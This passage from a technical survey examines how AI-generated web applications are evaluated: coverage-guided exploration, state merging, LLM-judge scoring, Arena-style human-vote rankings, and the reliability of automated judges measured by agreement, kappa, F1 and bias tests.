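Agreement of 61.6% is modest. Yang and colleagues point out that people also disagree about open-ended work, but they don't report how often two people agreed on these applications, so we can't tell how much it could improve. The four models were also close in quality, with overall Cookie-Bench scores within about five points of one another, which makes many of the pairs hard to judge.

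Some failures on Cookie-Bench come from the evaluator. All 856 recorded install failures among HTML applications happened because the evaluator timed out. Among React applications, 79% of the failures came from problems such as two programs trying to use the same network port, and the other 21% came from errors in the generated code.

### Measuring how much the agent has tried

Cookie has no measure of how much of an application its agent explored. WebCraftBench uses code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs at least once during a test. Suppose the to-do list contains this function, which runs when the user ticks an item:

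```
function tick(item) {
  item.done = true;
  updateCounter();
  if (filter === "Active") {
    hide(item);
  }
}
```

The function has four statements, counting the `if` condition as one. If the agent ticks an item in the All view, the first three run and `hide(item)` doesn't, so statement coverage is 3/4, or 75%. Ticking an item in the Active view raises it to 100%. Function coverage is a looser measure that counts only whether each function has run, so here it reaches 100% with the first tick.

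WebCraftBench measures coverage with Istanbul, an open-source tool that adds a counter to each statement in the generated JavaScript before the application runs. The counter goes up whenever its statement runs. Adding the counters failed for 7 of 6,273 applications, and the agent explored those without coverage data.

The explorer, Claude Opus 4.8, acts as a software tester. It works from a simplified version of the DOM and sees neither the source code nor the requirements. If three actions in a row add no coverage, the system gives the code that hasn't run to another model, which suggests in plain language what to try. For the function above, a useful suggestion would be to complete an item while the Active filter is on. Exploration ends when the explorer declares itself finished or after 100 steps.

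Liu and colleagues tested the suggestions on the 360 applications by Claude Opus 5 that they could deploy:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Median function coverage | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Applications with full coverage | 38 | 52 |
| Applications below 90% | 139 | 99 |
| Applications below 70% | 17 | 15 |

The improvement is small because the agent already did well without help, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of generated applications. Manual inspection showed that applications below 70% usually had a fault that stopped the agent from going further, such as an error on the first page. Suggestions can't help much with such faults, which would also stop a user.

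These figures measure function coverage, which may not distinguish ticking an item in the All view from ticking one in the Active view. Liu and colleagues also don't test whether the extra coverage brings the final scores closer to human judgments.

### Code that runs can still be wrong

An application can have full coverage and still not work. If the to-do list's counter wrongly includes completed items, the faulty line runs every time the user adds or ticks an item, so it counts as covered from the start.

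Coverage is even less useful when the fault is missing code. Suppose the model forgot the `if` block in the function above, so completed items stay on the screen in the Active view. The function then has only two statements, and ticking one item in the All view covers both. Coverage can reveal only untested code that exists, so here it could not prompt a suggestion to try the Active view.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured the gap between running faulty code and noticing the fault. They collected faulty programs that five models wrote for code benchmarks and kept 6,066 that were hard to catch. A test triggers a fault if the program's output differs from that of a correct program. It detects the fault only if it also flags the output as wrong.

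Test suites chosen for high statement coverage triggered 32.9% of these faults but detected only 1–2%. Language models had also written the expected outputs, and they tend to copy what the code does instead of working out what it should do. Writing the expected outputs from the task description improved detection by only about 6.6% on average. Detection rates would be higher for ordinary faults, since Hamidi and colleagues removed the easy ones. Human-written tests show a similar gap between running code and checking it. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of tests written by coding agents, cites mature test suites that run up to 51 percentage points more of the code than they check.

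Coverage is also a poor guide to which testing method finds the most failures. In *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran versions of Crawljax, an older program that explores websites automatically, on six open-source web applications. One version covered 49.12% of the code's branches on average and found 30 distinct failures, while another covered 45.55% and found 38. Coverage can show that a test left something out, but finding faults still requires judging the application against what it should do.

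### Merging pages into states

A long exploration produces more screenshots and page records than a judge can read at once, and many are nearly identical. WebCraftBench merges equivalent pages into states and builds a graph of those states connected by user actions. This graph contains the transitions the agent observed, unlike WebRISE's graph, which contains the transitions that ought to work.

A program removes scripts, styling and changeable attributes from each page record and replaces times and dates with fixed placeholders. It then merges pages with identical records into one state. If the to-do list displayed a clock, two visits a minute apart would count as the same state. A list with "buy milk" and a list with "buy bread" would presumably remain separate, although they offer the same functions.

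The choice of rule can greatly change the number of states found. In the six-application study, exact comparison of the pages split one application into 3,774 states, while a method based on machine learning found 27 in the same records. If the rule also guides the exploration, the program tests the same thing repeatedly when the rule splits states too finely, and skips untried features when it merges too many.

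WebCraftBench merges pages only after the agent has finished, so a bad merge can't misdirect the agent, but it could still mislead the judge. For example, many to-do lists mark an item as completed by changing an attribute. If the program removes that attribute, it may merge the list before and after the tick into one state, and the judge would then have to find the difference in the screenshots or the log.

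### Scores for aesthetics, usability and requirements

WebCraftBench scores three dimensions from 0 to 100. The aesthetics score is based on up to five screenshots, chosen to look as different as possible. The usability score is based on the state graph and the full record of actions, and covers criteria such as feedback, navigation and error recovery.

For both, one round of judging lists strengths and another lists defects. A final judge checks these claims against the evidence and gives a score $q$ from 0 to 5. It does this five times, and the result is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest scores. If $q_{(1)}$ to $q_{(5)}$ are the five scores in ascending order, the application gets

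$$s = 20 \times \frac{q_{(2)} + q_{(3)} + q_{(4)}}{3}$$

If five runs give scores of 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.6 and 4.9, the trimmed mean drops the 3.0 and the 4.9. The other three average 3.43, which scales to 68.7. An ordinary mean would give 72.8 because of the single high score. All five runs use the same lists of strengths and defects, so the trimmed mean doesn't correct mistakes in those lists that the final judge overlooks.

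Compared with a single round of judging, this procedure lowered the average aesthetics score by 15.5 points and the average usability score by 8.5. It also separated applications that had received similar scores in a single round, although lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

The judge receives the requirements only when it scores the third dimension. It searches the recorded pages, actions and screenshots, decides whether the application meets each requirement, and cites evidence from the run. Functional, content and visual requirements have separate scores, each the percentage met.

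Models differ much more in aesthetics than in the share of requirements they meet, so a plain average of the scores would mostly reflect aesthetics. Liu and colleagues therefore convert each score into a z-score, which gives a model's distance from the average in standard deviations:

$$z_{m,j} = \frac{\bar{x}_{m,j} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\bar{x}_{m,j}$ is model $m$'s average score on component $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages across the 17 models. Claude Opus 5 scored 69.6 for usability, where the mean was 60.1 and the standard deviation about 5.4, so its z-score is 9.5/5.4, or about 1.76. The overall score is the average of the z-scores for aesthetics, usability and requirements. The requirements z-score is the average of the z-scores for functional, content and visual requirements, so each of these three has a weight of one-ninth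 in the overall score.

| Model | Aesthetics | Usability | Functional requirements met | Overall z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.5 | 69.6 | 96.7% | +1.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.1 | 64.7 | 95.4% | +1.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 96.9% | +0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 97.6% | +0.76 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.4 | 52.3 | 87.2% | −1.42 |
| Average of all 17 | 43.6 | 60.1 | 93.7% | 0 |

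The requirement scores are close to saturation, with 16 of the 17 models meeting more than 90% of the functional requirements. Converting them to z-scores makes this hard to see because it magnifies the small differences between models. Many of the applications could still be incomplete. The average task has 13.8 requirements, so a model that meets 95% of them would miss at least one in about half of its applications if the misses were random.

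A z-score also depends on which models take part. Adding several weak models would raise everyone else's score without any change in their applications.

Aesthetics and usability scores correlate at 0.85 across models, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, but at only 0.36 across individual applications. Each model's score is an average over hundreds of applications, and strong models tend to do well on both dimensions. Across individual applications, differences in aesthetics account for only about 13% of the variation in usability, though random errors in the scores may weaken the relationship. Someone choosing a model could learn a fair amount about usability from aesthetics scores alone, but would still need to click through an attractive application to judge how usable it is.

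### Replacing the judge and comparing with people

Claude Opus 4.8 explored and judged all the applications, including its own. To check for bias, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash score the same records. The average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7, but the ranking hardly changed. Of the 136 pairs of models, 130 stayed in the same order, and no model moved by more than two places. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from sixth to seventh, which suggests it had not favored itself much. This check covers only the scoring, because both judges relied on Claude's exploration and neither had evidence of features Claude overlooked.

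For the comparison with people, Liu and colleagues used 197 pairs of applications from the company's internal copy of Code Arena, where users had voted for the one they preferred. The benchmark favored the same application in 168 pairs, or 85.3%. Agreement was higher when the two overall scores were further apart:

| Difference between the overall scores | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
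| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

This pattern is reassuring, because a useful score should be least reliable when two applications are nearly equal. A small difference in score is therefore weak evidence of which application people would choose. The overall figure is much higher than Cookie's 61.6%, but the two studies used different applications and different kinds of human judgment. Six annotators had also reviewed and corrected the votes in the WebCraftBench comparison to remove careless ones, which probably made the votes easier to match.

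Among the 50 pairs with the largest differences, the benchmark disagreed with the human vote once, over a Sudoku game. The person chose the application with the more polished page, although its game crashed soon after the player entered it. The benchmark ranked a plainer, working version higher. We can't tell from the vote whether the person ever started the game or cared more about its appearance. The benchmark's pick was better for anyone who wanted to play Sudoku.

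## Rankings from human votes

The Sudoku vote came from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. The company Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the public site and ranks models using its visitors' votes.

### One request, two applications

A visitor to Arena types a request, such as "Build a markdown editor with dark mode", and two models each build the application. Arena hides the models' names. Both models work as agents that create and edit files, and the visitor can watch them work and try both applications in a live preview before choosing one. Arena lists functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design and taste as criteria, but the main ranking gives each model a single rating.

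Code Arena replaced WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024. The older site's instructions required every model to write a single React component in TypeScript and style it with Tailwind, a library of ready-made CSS (Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, *WebDev Arena*). Willison remarked at the launch that this made the site a benchmark of those three technologies (*WebDev Arena*, 2024).

Most models also had to deliver their code in a fixed structure, with separate fields for details such as the title and the libraries used. Four models competed both with and without this structure, and all four were rated higher without it, by 13 to 89 points. The smallest gain could be due to chance, but the largest shows that the generation harness can greatly affect a rating.

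After the relaunch in November 2025, models could use tools, work on several files and revise the application over several turns. Arena started the new ranking from zero because the old votes came from a different environment and scoring system. A model that writes one good React file may be poor at working through a project with tools, and combining the old and new votes would have mixed the two abilities in one rating.

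### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would depend on which opponents a model happened to face. Arena's rankings therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\beta_i$. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

Suppose $e^{\beta}$ is 4 for model A, 2 for model B and 1 for model C. A beats B with probability 4/6, or 67%, and B beats C just as often. A beats C with probability 4/5, or 80%, and the method can estimate this even if nobody has compared A with C. In practice, a program finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes.

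Vichare and colleagues compare the resulting ratings to Elo ratings in chess. On the usual chess scale, a model with rating $R_i$ beats one with rating $R_j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

On 19 June 2026, Code Arena's web-development ranking covered 90 models and 391,241 votes. Arena (2026) rated Claude Fable 5 at 1654 and GLM-5.2 at 1593. If Arena uses the 400-point scale, the 61-point gap means Claude would win about 59% of their matches. On the same scale, Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model rated 1201, would beat Claude about 7% of the time.

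### Confidence intervals and shared ranks

A rating calculated from a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so these rankings come with confidence intervals. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) calculate the intervals for *BigCodeArena*, a voting site for many kinds of code, by resampling the votes. They draw votes at random from the full set, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as before, then recalculate the ratings. They do this 100 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

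LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) shows how intervals lead to shared ranks. These were the top five of 34 models on 9 January 2026:

| Place | Developer | Rating | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 1511 ± 10 | 5,730 | 1 |
| 2 | OpenAI | 1481 ± 17 | 1,647 | 2–5 |
| 3 | Anthropic | 1479 ± 10 | 5,445 | 2–4 |
| 4 | Google | 1468 ± 8 | 11,612 | 2–5 |
| 5 | Google | 1455 ± 10 | 4,997 | 3–6 |

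The OpenAI model's interval runs from 1464 to 1498. Only the leader's interval lies entirely above that, so the OpenAI model can't be first but could be second. The next three models' intervals overlap with its interval, so it could also be fifth. Each of the models in places 8 to 14 could be eighth.

The intervals account only for random variation in which votes were collected. They would be just as narrow if the voters had unusual tastes or barely tested the applications.

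The June ratings are out of date. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company recalculated Claude Fable 5's rating in July using only votes from 1 July onward, so the 61-point gap may have changed. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a new version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max entered the web ranking in fourth place in the week to 6 September. By late October, Arena had also added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

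In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which can give a new model its first rating using votes generated by a model trained on past human votes. Arena labels these ratings as automatic and uses them until enough people have voted.

### What people ask for

Arena sorted more than 250,000 Code Arena requests from a five-month period into seven categories, which can overlap. The largest category, about 29% of requests, is applications modeled on something that already exists, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows. Simulations, which include financial calculators, make up about 15%. The other categories are games, marketing and information sites, data applications such as dashboards, consumer applications such as shops and chat, and tools for creating or editing things.

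Marketing sites, data applications and consumer applications make up a growing share of requests on Code Arena, while the share for games and simulations is shrinking. MiniAppBench's rule against template-like applications would probably exclude many of the trackers and internal tools in the data category, so its results may be of little use for judging how well models handle such requests.

Model rankings also vary by category. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 was especially strong in simulations and games, while Meta's Muse Spark stood out in marketing sites and consumer applications. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one strength for all requests, so the overall rating depends on the mix of requests. For someone who wants a physics demonstration, the simulation ranking is more useful than the overall rating.

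The site can influence that mix. WebDev Arena's home screen offered sample requests, and Vichare and colleagues found that a large share of the votes came from them. The five most common requests, which together appeared 16,012 times, were for clones of a code editor, WhatsApp and Hacker News, a game of chess, and a Twitter profile page. Removing repeated requests cut the data from 103,096 votes to 61,473 but hardly changed the order of the models. This doesn't show whether the remaining requests resemble what people need at work.

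### What goes into a vote

Human votes avoid several problems of automated scoring. They require no reference implementation or checklist, so a to-do app can have any layout and button labels. The voter has usually written the request and knows what it was meant to achieve. Voters can also reward details that nobody would have thought to put on a checklist, such as a pleasant animation or a sensible default. Votes may still distinguish between models when checklist scores are close to saturation, as they are in WebCraftBench.

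However, as with the Sudoku game, the vote doesn't record the reason for the choice. Suppose one to-do list looks plain and works perfectly, while the other looks better but keeps showing completed items in the Active view. A visitor who adds two items and ticks one in the All view will not see the fault and may well choose the better-looking list. Another visitor may find the fault but choose the same list because the fault seems minor, and the ranking counts both votes the same way.

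Speed can also affect votes. On Code Arena, visitors can see the applications while the models build them, so they may favor the model that finishes first. To avoid this, Zhuo and colleagues show both results only when both are ready. Arena records the delay with each vote, so it could measure the effect. The position of the applications seems to matter less. WebDev Arena's voters chose model A in 36.6% of cases and model B in 37%. However, Arena found a preference for the model on the left in a different set of votes, from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and corrected several of its other rankings for it.

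We don't know how long a typical visitor tests an application, but many seem to put little effort into their requests. Half of the requests on WebDev Arena were at most 11 tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the request is "Build a game of chess", anyone can judge the board at a glance, but checking whether the program handles castling correctly takes several moves and some knowledge of the rules. Faults that appear only after long use, such as lost data, are even less likely to affect a vote.

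The voters are also self-selected. They enjoy comparing models or want free access to them, and they may care more about novelty than someone who needs an invoice form that day.

Ratings also don't show whether the applications were good. On WebDev Arena, 18% of votes were for "both bad", often because the code didn't compile or a library was missing. Zhuo and colleagues count "both bad" as a tie on their own site, so two broken applications affect the ratings the same way as a tie between two excellent ones. If every model improved by the same amount, the ratings would stay the same.

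Arena also has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks, because it began selling evaluations to model developers and other businesses in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service now has annualized revenue of $100 million. These sales are a reason to want voting data that outsiders can check, though they are not evidence that Arena has favored any customer.

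### Other voters and other questions

BigCodeArena lets users run the code, edit it and try the result, and it publishes its data and software. In 2025 it compared ten models. Over five months it collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues kept only the 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user had sent at least two messages and the code had run. This filter removed the quickest impressions, but it also removed two-thirds of the data.

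OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest on BigCodeArena, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet close behind. On WebDev Arena at about the same time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 147 points ahead of o3-mini. One likely reason for the difference is that BigCodeArena covers ten languages and includes algorithm problems and scientific computing. That may not fully explain it, since o3-mini also did well on BigCodeArena's React applications. BigCodeArena's longer conversations and hidden speed differences may also have helped o3-mini.

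*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) uses votes from professionals instead of site visitors. It compares ten commercial text-to-app tools, such as Lovable and Replit, which build a site or application from a description. Each tool responded to the same 30 requests, 20 for websites and 10 for web applications with saved data. The 194 designers, developers and researchers saw two results at a time and had to view each page in full before choosing the one they would be "more likely to deliver to a client". They could not choose a tie.

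This produced 4,075 comparisons. Jung and colleagues turned them into ratings with TrueSkill, which starts every tool at 25 points and updates the tool's rating and uncertainty after each match. Orchids came first with a rating of 30.1 and won 67.5% of its matches. Figma Make was second with 27.5 and 57.1%, and Replit was last with 21.0 and 38.9%. Several of the tools probably use the same underlying models, so their instructions, templates and images must account for much of the difference.

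Orchids' lead over Figma Make is unlikely to be luck, because their win rates are ten percentage points apart and the tools averaged about 815 comparisons each, enough to measure a win rate to within about three points. Their published intervals do overlap, however, which on Arena would mean a shared rank. The lead also may not be entirely fair, because Figma Make accepts only 500 characters and so received shortened requests.

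Using experts doesn't solve the problem of brief testing. The experts were supposed to make 60 comparisons each but averaged 21. The study also deliberately measures only visual quality, so a web app that fails to save its data could still win. Jung and colleagues note that expert taste matches ordinary users' taste only moderately well, so the ranking is more useful to a designer choosing a tool for client work than to someone who wants a calculator.

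Design Arena, like Code Arena, relies on blind votes from internet users, but it divides them into more categories. *Web design* (Rozier, 2026) lists 23 separate rankings as of 20 November 2026, including ones for websites, games, mobile applications and 3D graphics. The two sites can rank the same models differently. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 overtook Claude Fable 5 to lead Design Arena's HTML ranking, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026). Six days before that report, Code Arena had Claude 61 points ahead. A lead of that size gives Claude a 59% chance of winning a vote, which is a small enough advantage that differences in the sites' visitors or requests could reverse it.

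## How reliable automated judges are

Researchers usually test an automated judge by having people examine the same applications and counting how often the verdicts match. This measure, called human agreement, is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because people also disagree with one another.

### Relabelling the votes

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 654 pairs of applications from WebDev Arena. They started with 10,501 requests and removed duplicates, requests that were unclear or needed little interaction, and applications that didn't run. Each remaining pair had a visitor's vote, but Li and colleagues suspected that many votes reflected personal taste, so two expert annotators judged 100 pairs again.

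The annotators agreed with each other on only 65.0% of the pairs and with the original votes on 53.0%. Excluding ties, agreement rose to 91.3% and 77.4%. The annotators mostly disagreed about whether a pair was a tie, and rarely about which application was better.

Li and colleagues then introduced rubric trees, which split a request into its intention, static elements and dynamic behavior, and divide each of these further until only yes-or-no tests remain. For the to-do list, one test might be whether an item ticked in the Active view disappears. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the trees for the full set, averaging about 30 tests each.

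| Who is compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator and original vote, no rubric | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two annotators, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Annotators with human-written rubrics | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Annotators with model-written rubrics | 90.0% | 95.1% |

Rubrics make the labels more consistent, partly because everyone counts the same things. The guidelines also prioritize working features over appearance unless the request is about design. The new labels are therefore a good test of whether a judge can apply a standard, but a weaker test of whether it can predict what users like.

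The best judge, GPT-4.1, matched the new labels on 70.34% of the pairs, and people matched them on 84.56%. GPT-4.1 saw the request, both programs' code and a screenshot of each opening page. Its agreement fell to 69.57% without the screenshots and to 60.55% without the code, so it relied mainly on the code.

Much of the gap between GPT-4.1 and people may come from ties. Without the 109 tied pairs, GPT-4.1's agreement was 83.49%. If both figures come from the same verdicts, it was right on 455 of the 545 pairs with a winner and on only 5 of the ties. The scoring rule made missed ties likely, because a pair counted as a tie only when its two totals were within one point on a 65-point scale.

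An agentic judge that operated the applications and checked them against the rubric trees reached only 60.55%, but it graded each application separately, which is harder than comparing two side by side. GPT-4.1 reached 65.0% when it graded applications separately with the same rubrics, so operating the applications still didn't help, though the agentic judge trailed by less than five points.

### Equivalent features and impossible actions

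Li and colleagues identify two main types of failure. In the first, a judge doesn't recognize that two implementations are equivalent. One rubric required a row of stars for rating "Demonstration", and the page had the same row under the label "Presentation". People accepted it, but a language model and a browser agent both rejected it, although their instructions allowed different wording. A script that looks for fixed labels makes the same mistake.

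The second type is misjudging whether a user can carry out an action. To measure this, Li and colleagues created 502 small tasks, such as opening a "Market" tab to see a list of cryptocurrencies. People tried each task and found 279 possible and 223 impossible. The table compares GPT-4.1, which read the code, with UI-TARS-1.5, a ByteDance agent that used the application. The last two rows are calculated from the published precision and recall.

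| | GPT-4.1, reading the code | UI-TARS-1.5, using the application |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| Possible tasks judged possible | 90% | 70% |
| Impossible tasks judged possible | 43% | 19% |
| All tasks judged possible (true share: 56%) | 69% | 47% |

The two judges are equally accurate but make opposite errors. A model that reads the code may find the function for a button and mark the button as working when it doesn't work, while an agent may fail to find a working button and mark the feature as missing. Switching judges would therefore give a benchmark a very different pass rate.

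### Newer judges

The models in WebDevJudge date from 2024 and 2025. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger set of 6,858 pairs from Code Arena. The set excludes ties and includes only votes from users who spent between one and ten minutes with the applications.

Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with a record of an agent using each application for up to 30 steps. GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, did not improve significantly with the extra evidence.

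These figures are well below GPT-4.1's 83.49% on pairs without ties, but the newer judges may not be worse, because the two studies used different labels. Chi and colleagues compare judges with users' raw votes, while Li and colleagues used labels from experts with rubrics. Those experts had matched only 77.4% of the original votes. If Code Arena's votes are about as variable, a judge as good as the experts would score about 77%, which puts 69.1% about 8 points below the practical limit.

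Chi and colleagues also tested whether judges can tell if a game meets a requirement. They turned users' complaints into 323 requirements that a version of a game failed, and found 89 that a version met. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge they tested, correctly identified 92.1% of the met requirements and 71.1% of the failed ones when it played the games. With the code alone, it identified 91.0% and 63.0%. Playing helped, but the judge still missed almost three in ten failures, even though it was given each requirement to check.

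Related work gives no reason to expect that newer models or more elaborate judges will make automated judging reliable on their own. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than older judges at rating code summaries, commit messages and code readability. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares five judges that gather their own evidence and finds uneven gains on tests of human preference.

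### An evaluator that matched people 36% of the time

Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Code Bench*, compared four models as evaluators of complete web applications. Three models had each built six applications. The evaluators had to carry out 1,401 steps on these 18 applications and mark each one pass or fail. Two of three human reviewers also tested each application by hand, without knowing which model had built it.

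| Evaluator | Average agreement with the human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

Pairs of human reviewers agreed on 88.6% to 93.6% of the steps, so the first three evaluators came fairly close to human performance. Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark, says getting a browser agent to match human testers took engineering work.

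Tran and colleagues don't explain why GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 36% of steps. Tossing a coin for each step would give about 50% agreement, so GPT-5.2 must have made systematic errors. It may have marked nearly every step as a fail. It would then agree with people only on the steps they also failed, which would give about 36% agreement if people failed about a third of the steps.

Two details support this explanation. The benchmark marks a whole workflow, a sequence of about ten steps, as failed if the evaluator doesn't return its answer in the required format. GPT-5.2 also cost $0.093 per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A lower price per token could explain some of the difference, but many of GPT-5.2's runs may also have ended early.

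Format problems of this kind occurred in *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), a study of judges for code, where one general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time. GPT-5.2 may also be a strict judge, as it was in MiniAppBench. If technical failures caused most of the low agreement, the result is weak evidence about GPT-5.2's ability to judge applications.

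Even 86.4% agreement on steps leaves some doubt about the final scores. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps pass, so a ten-step workflow can have one failed step and still pass. At 86.4% agreement, the evaluator and a person would disagree on more than one step in an average workflow. They could therefore agree less often on whole workflows than on steps, but Tran and colleagues don't report how often they agree on whole workflows.

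### Why agreement figures can't be ranked

The table below compares the main agreement figures. The last column shows how often a judge would be right if it always gave the most common verdict.

| Study | What the judge decides | Agreement | Always giving the most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Better of two, or a tie | 70.3% | 42.2% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1, no ties | Better of two | 83.5% | 50.6% |
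| Chi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | Better of two, no ties | 69.1% | About 50% |
| Liu and colleagues, WebCraftBench | Better of two, with corrected votes | 85.3% | About 50% |
| Yang and colleagues, Cookie | Better of two, or a tie | 61.6% | Not published |
| Tran and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Whether a step passes | 86.4% | Not published |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2's applications | Whether an application passes | 92.3% | 56.5% |
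| Zhang and colleagues, GLM-4.7's applications | Whether an application passes | 94.5% | 81.5% |

The last row shows the problem most clearly. Experts passed only 18.5% of GLM-4.7's applications in MiniAppBench, so a judge that failed every application would be right 81.5% of the time. GPT-5.2, one of the candidate judges, had this accuracy because it passed none of them at a pass threshold of 0.9.

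Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "pass",

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that always outputs "fail" has $p_o = p_e = 0.815$, so its kappa is 0. MiniAppBench's actual judge, Gemini 3 Pro, passed 18.5% of GLM-4.7's applications, the same share as the experts. Chance agreement is therefore 0.185² + 0.815², or about 0.70, and kappa is (0.945 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.82.

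The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.84 for GPT-5.2's applications. The judge was less accurate on them, at 92.3% instead of 94.5%, but its kappa was slightly higher because about half of the applications passed, so guessing would have been right less often. The difference in kappa is too small to matter, so the higher accuracy is not evidence of better judging.

Most of the 412 requirements were broken, so Chi and colleagues average the share of broken requirements and the share of working requirements that a judge identifies correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 81.6% on this measure. It was right on only about 76% of all requirements, less than the 78% it would have scored by calling every one broken. The average is more informative because always answering "broken" would score only 50% on it.

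A ranking from automated judges can still be useful when kappa for single verdicts is low. *LH-Bench* (2026) tested agents that turned designs into working interfaces. The model judges and a human expert agreed on individual results only slightly more than chance (kappa 0.08), but they agreed on the main division in the ranking. The judges also separated the top two agents, while the expert's preferences did not.

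### The F1 scores in MiniAppBench

Zhang and colleagues also report F1, a measure that ignores cases in which both sides say "fail". If $TP$ is the number of applications that both the judge and the experts pass, $FP$ the number that only the judge passes, and $FN$ the number that only the experts pass,

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

For GLM-4.7, the judge and the experts each passed 37 of the 200 applications and disagreed on about 11. F1 should therefore be about (37 + 37 − 11) / (37 + 37), or 85%, but the published value is 94.5%, the same as the accuracy.

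The published values probably use a different kind of F1, which averages the F1 for passes and the F1 for fails, weighted by how common each verdict is. Calculating it this way gives the published values for all three models to within 0.1 points. Because most applications fail, this average depends mostly on the F1 for fails, so it no longer corrects for guessing "fail".

The mismatch also affects how Zhang and colleagues chose their judge. They picked Gemini 3 Pro for its average F1 of 92.4%, but its rivals' scores follow the ordinary formula, which would give Gemini an average of about 86%. Gemini was still the right choice, since the next-best judge had 69% at the same threshold.

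### How good people are at the same task

An agreement figure also needs a human baseline. He and colleagues point out that many studies use an unfair one. These studies compare the automated judge with the combined verdict of several people, which averages out individual errors, but compare each person with other individuals. A fairer method leaves out one person at a time and compares that person with the combined verdict of the rest. By this measure, the best automated judges from three earlier studies all did worse than people overall.

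MiniAppBench compared its judge with the combined verdict of four experts and found a kappa of about 0.8. The experts' agreement with one another, on a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.89. The judge may fall further short of a single expert than these figures show, because one expert compared with the other three combined might well score above 0.89. Vibe Code Bench's comparison is fairer in this respect because it compares individuals throughout.

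### Position, prompts and the judge's own family

The order in which an automated judge receives two applications can change its verdict. When Li and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in about one pair in six, nearly always favoring whichever application came second. DeepSeek-V3 more often favored the first. This bias had little effect on overall agreement because each position won about equally often, but it could distort a benchmark that always showed the new model's application second.

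The judge's prompt can also change the verdict. Zhao and colleagues added irrelevant cues to the prompt while keeping the code the same. With a distracting cue, a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better of two unit tests fell from 77.46% to 62.51%.

Self-preference is a more serious concern for rankings. A judge has this bias if it scores applications built by itself or related models higher than they deserve. A high score alone doesn't prove bias, because the applications may be good. MiniAppBench allows a better test because experts labelled applications built by three of its candidate judges. The table shows the share of applications that each judge passed at the benchmark's usual threshold.

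| Judge | GPT-5.2's applications | Gemini 3 Pro's applications | GLM-4.7's applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 43.5% | 26.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 28.0% | 18.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.0% | 32.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.5% | 21.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 75.5% | 50.5% | 39.0% |

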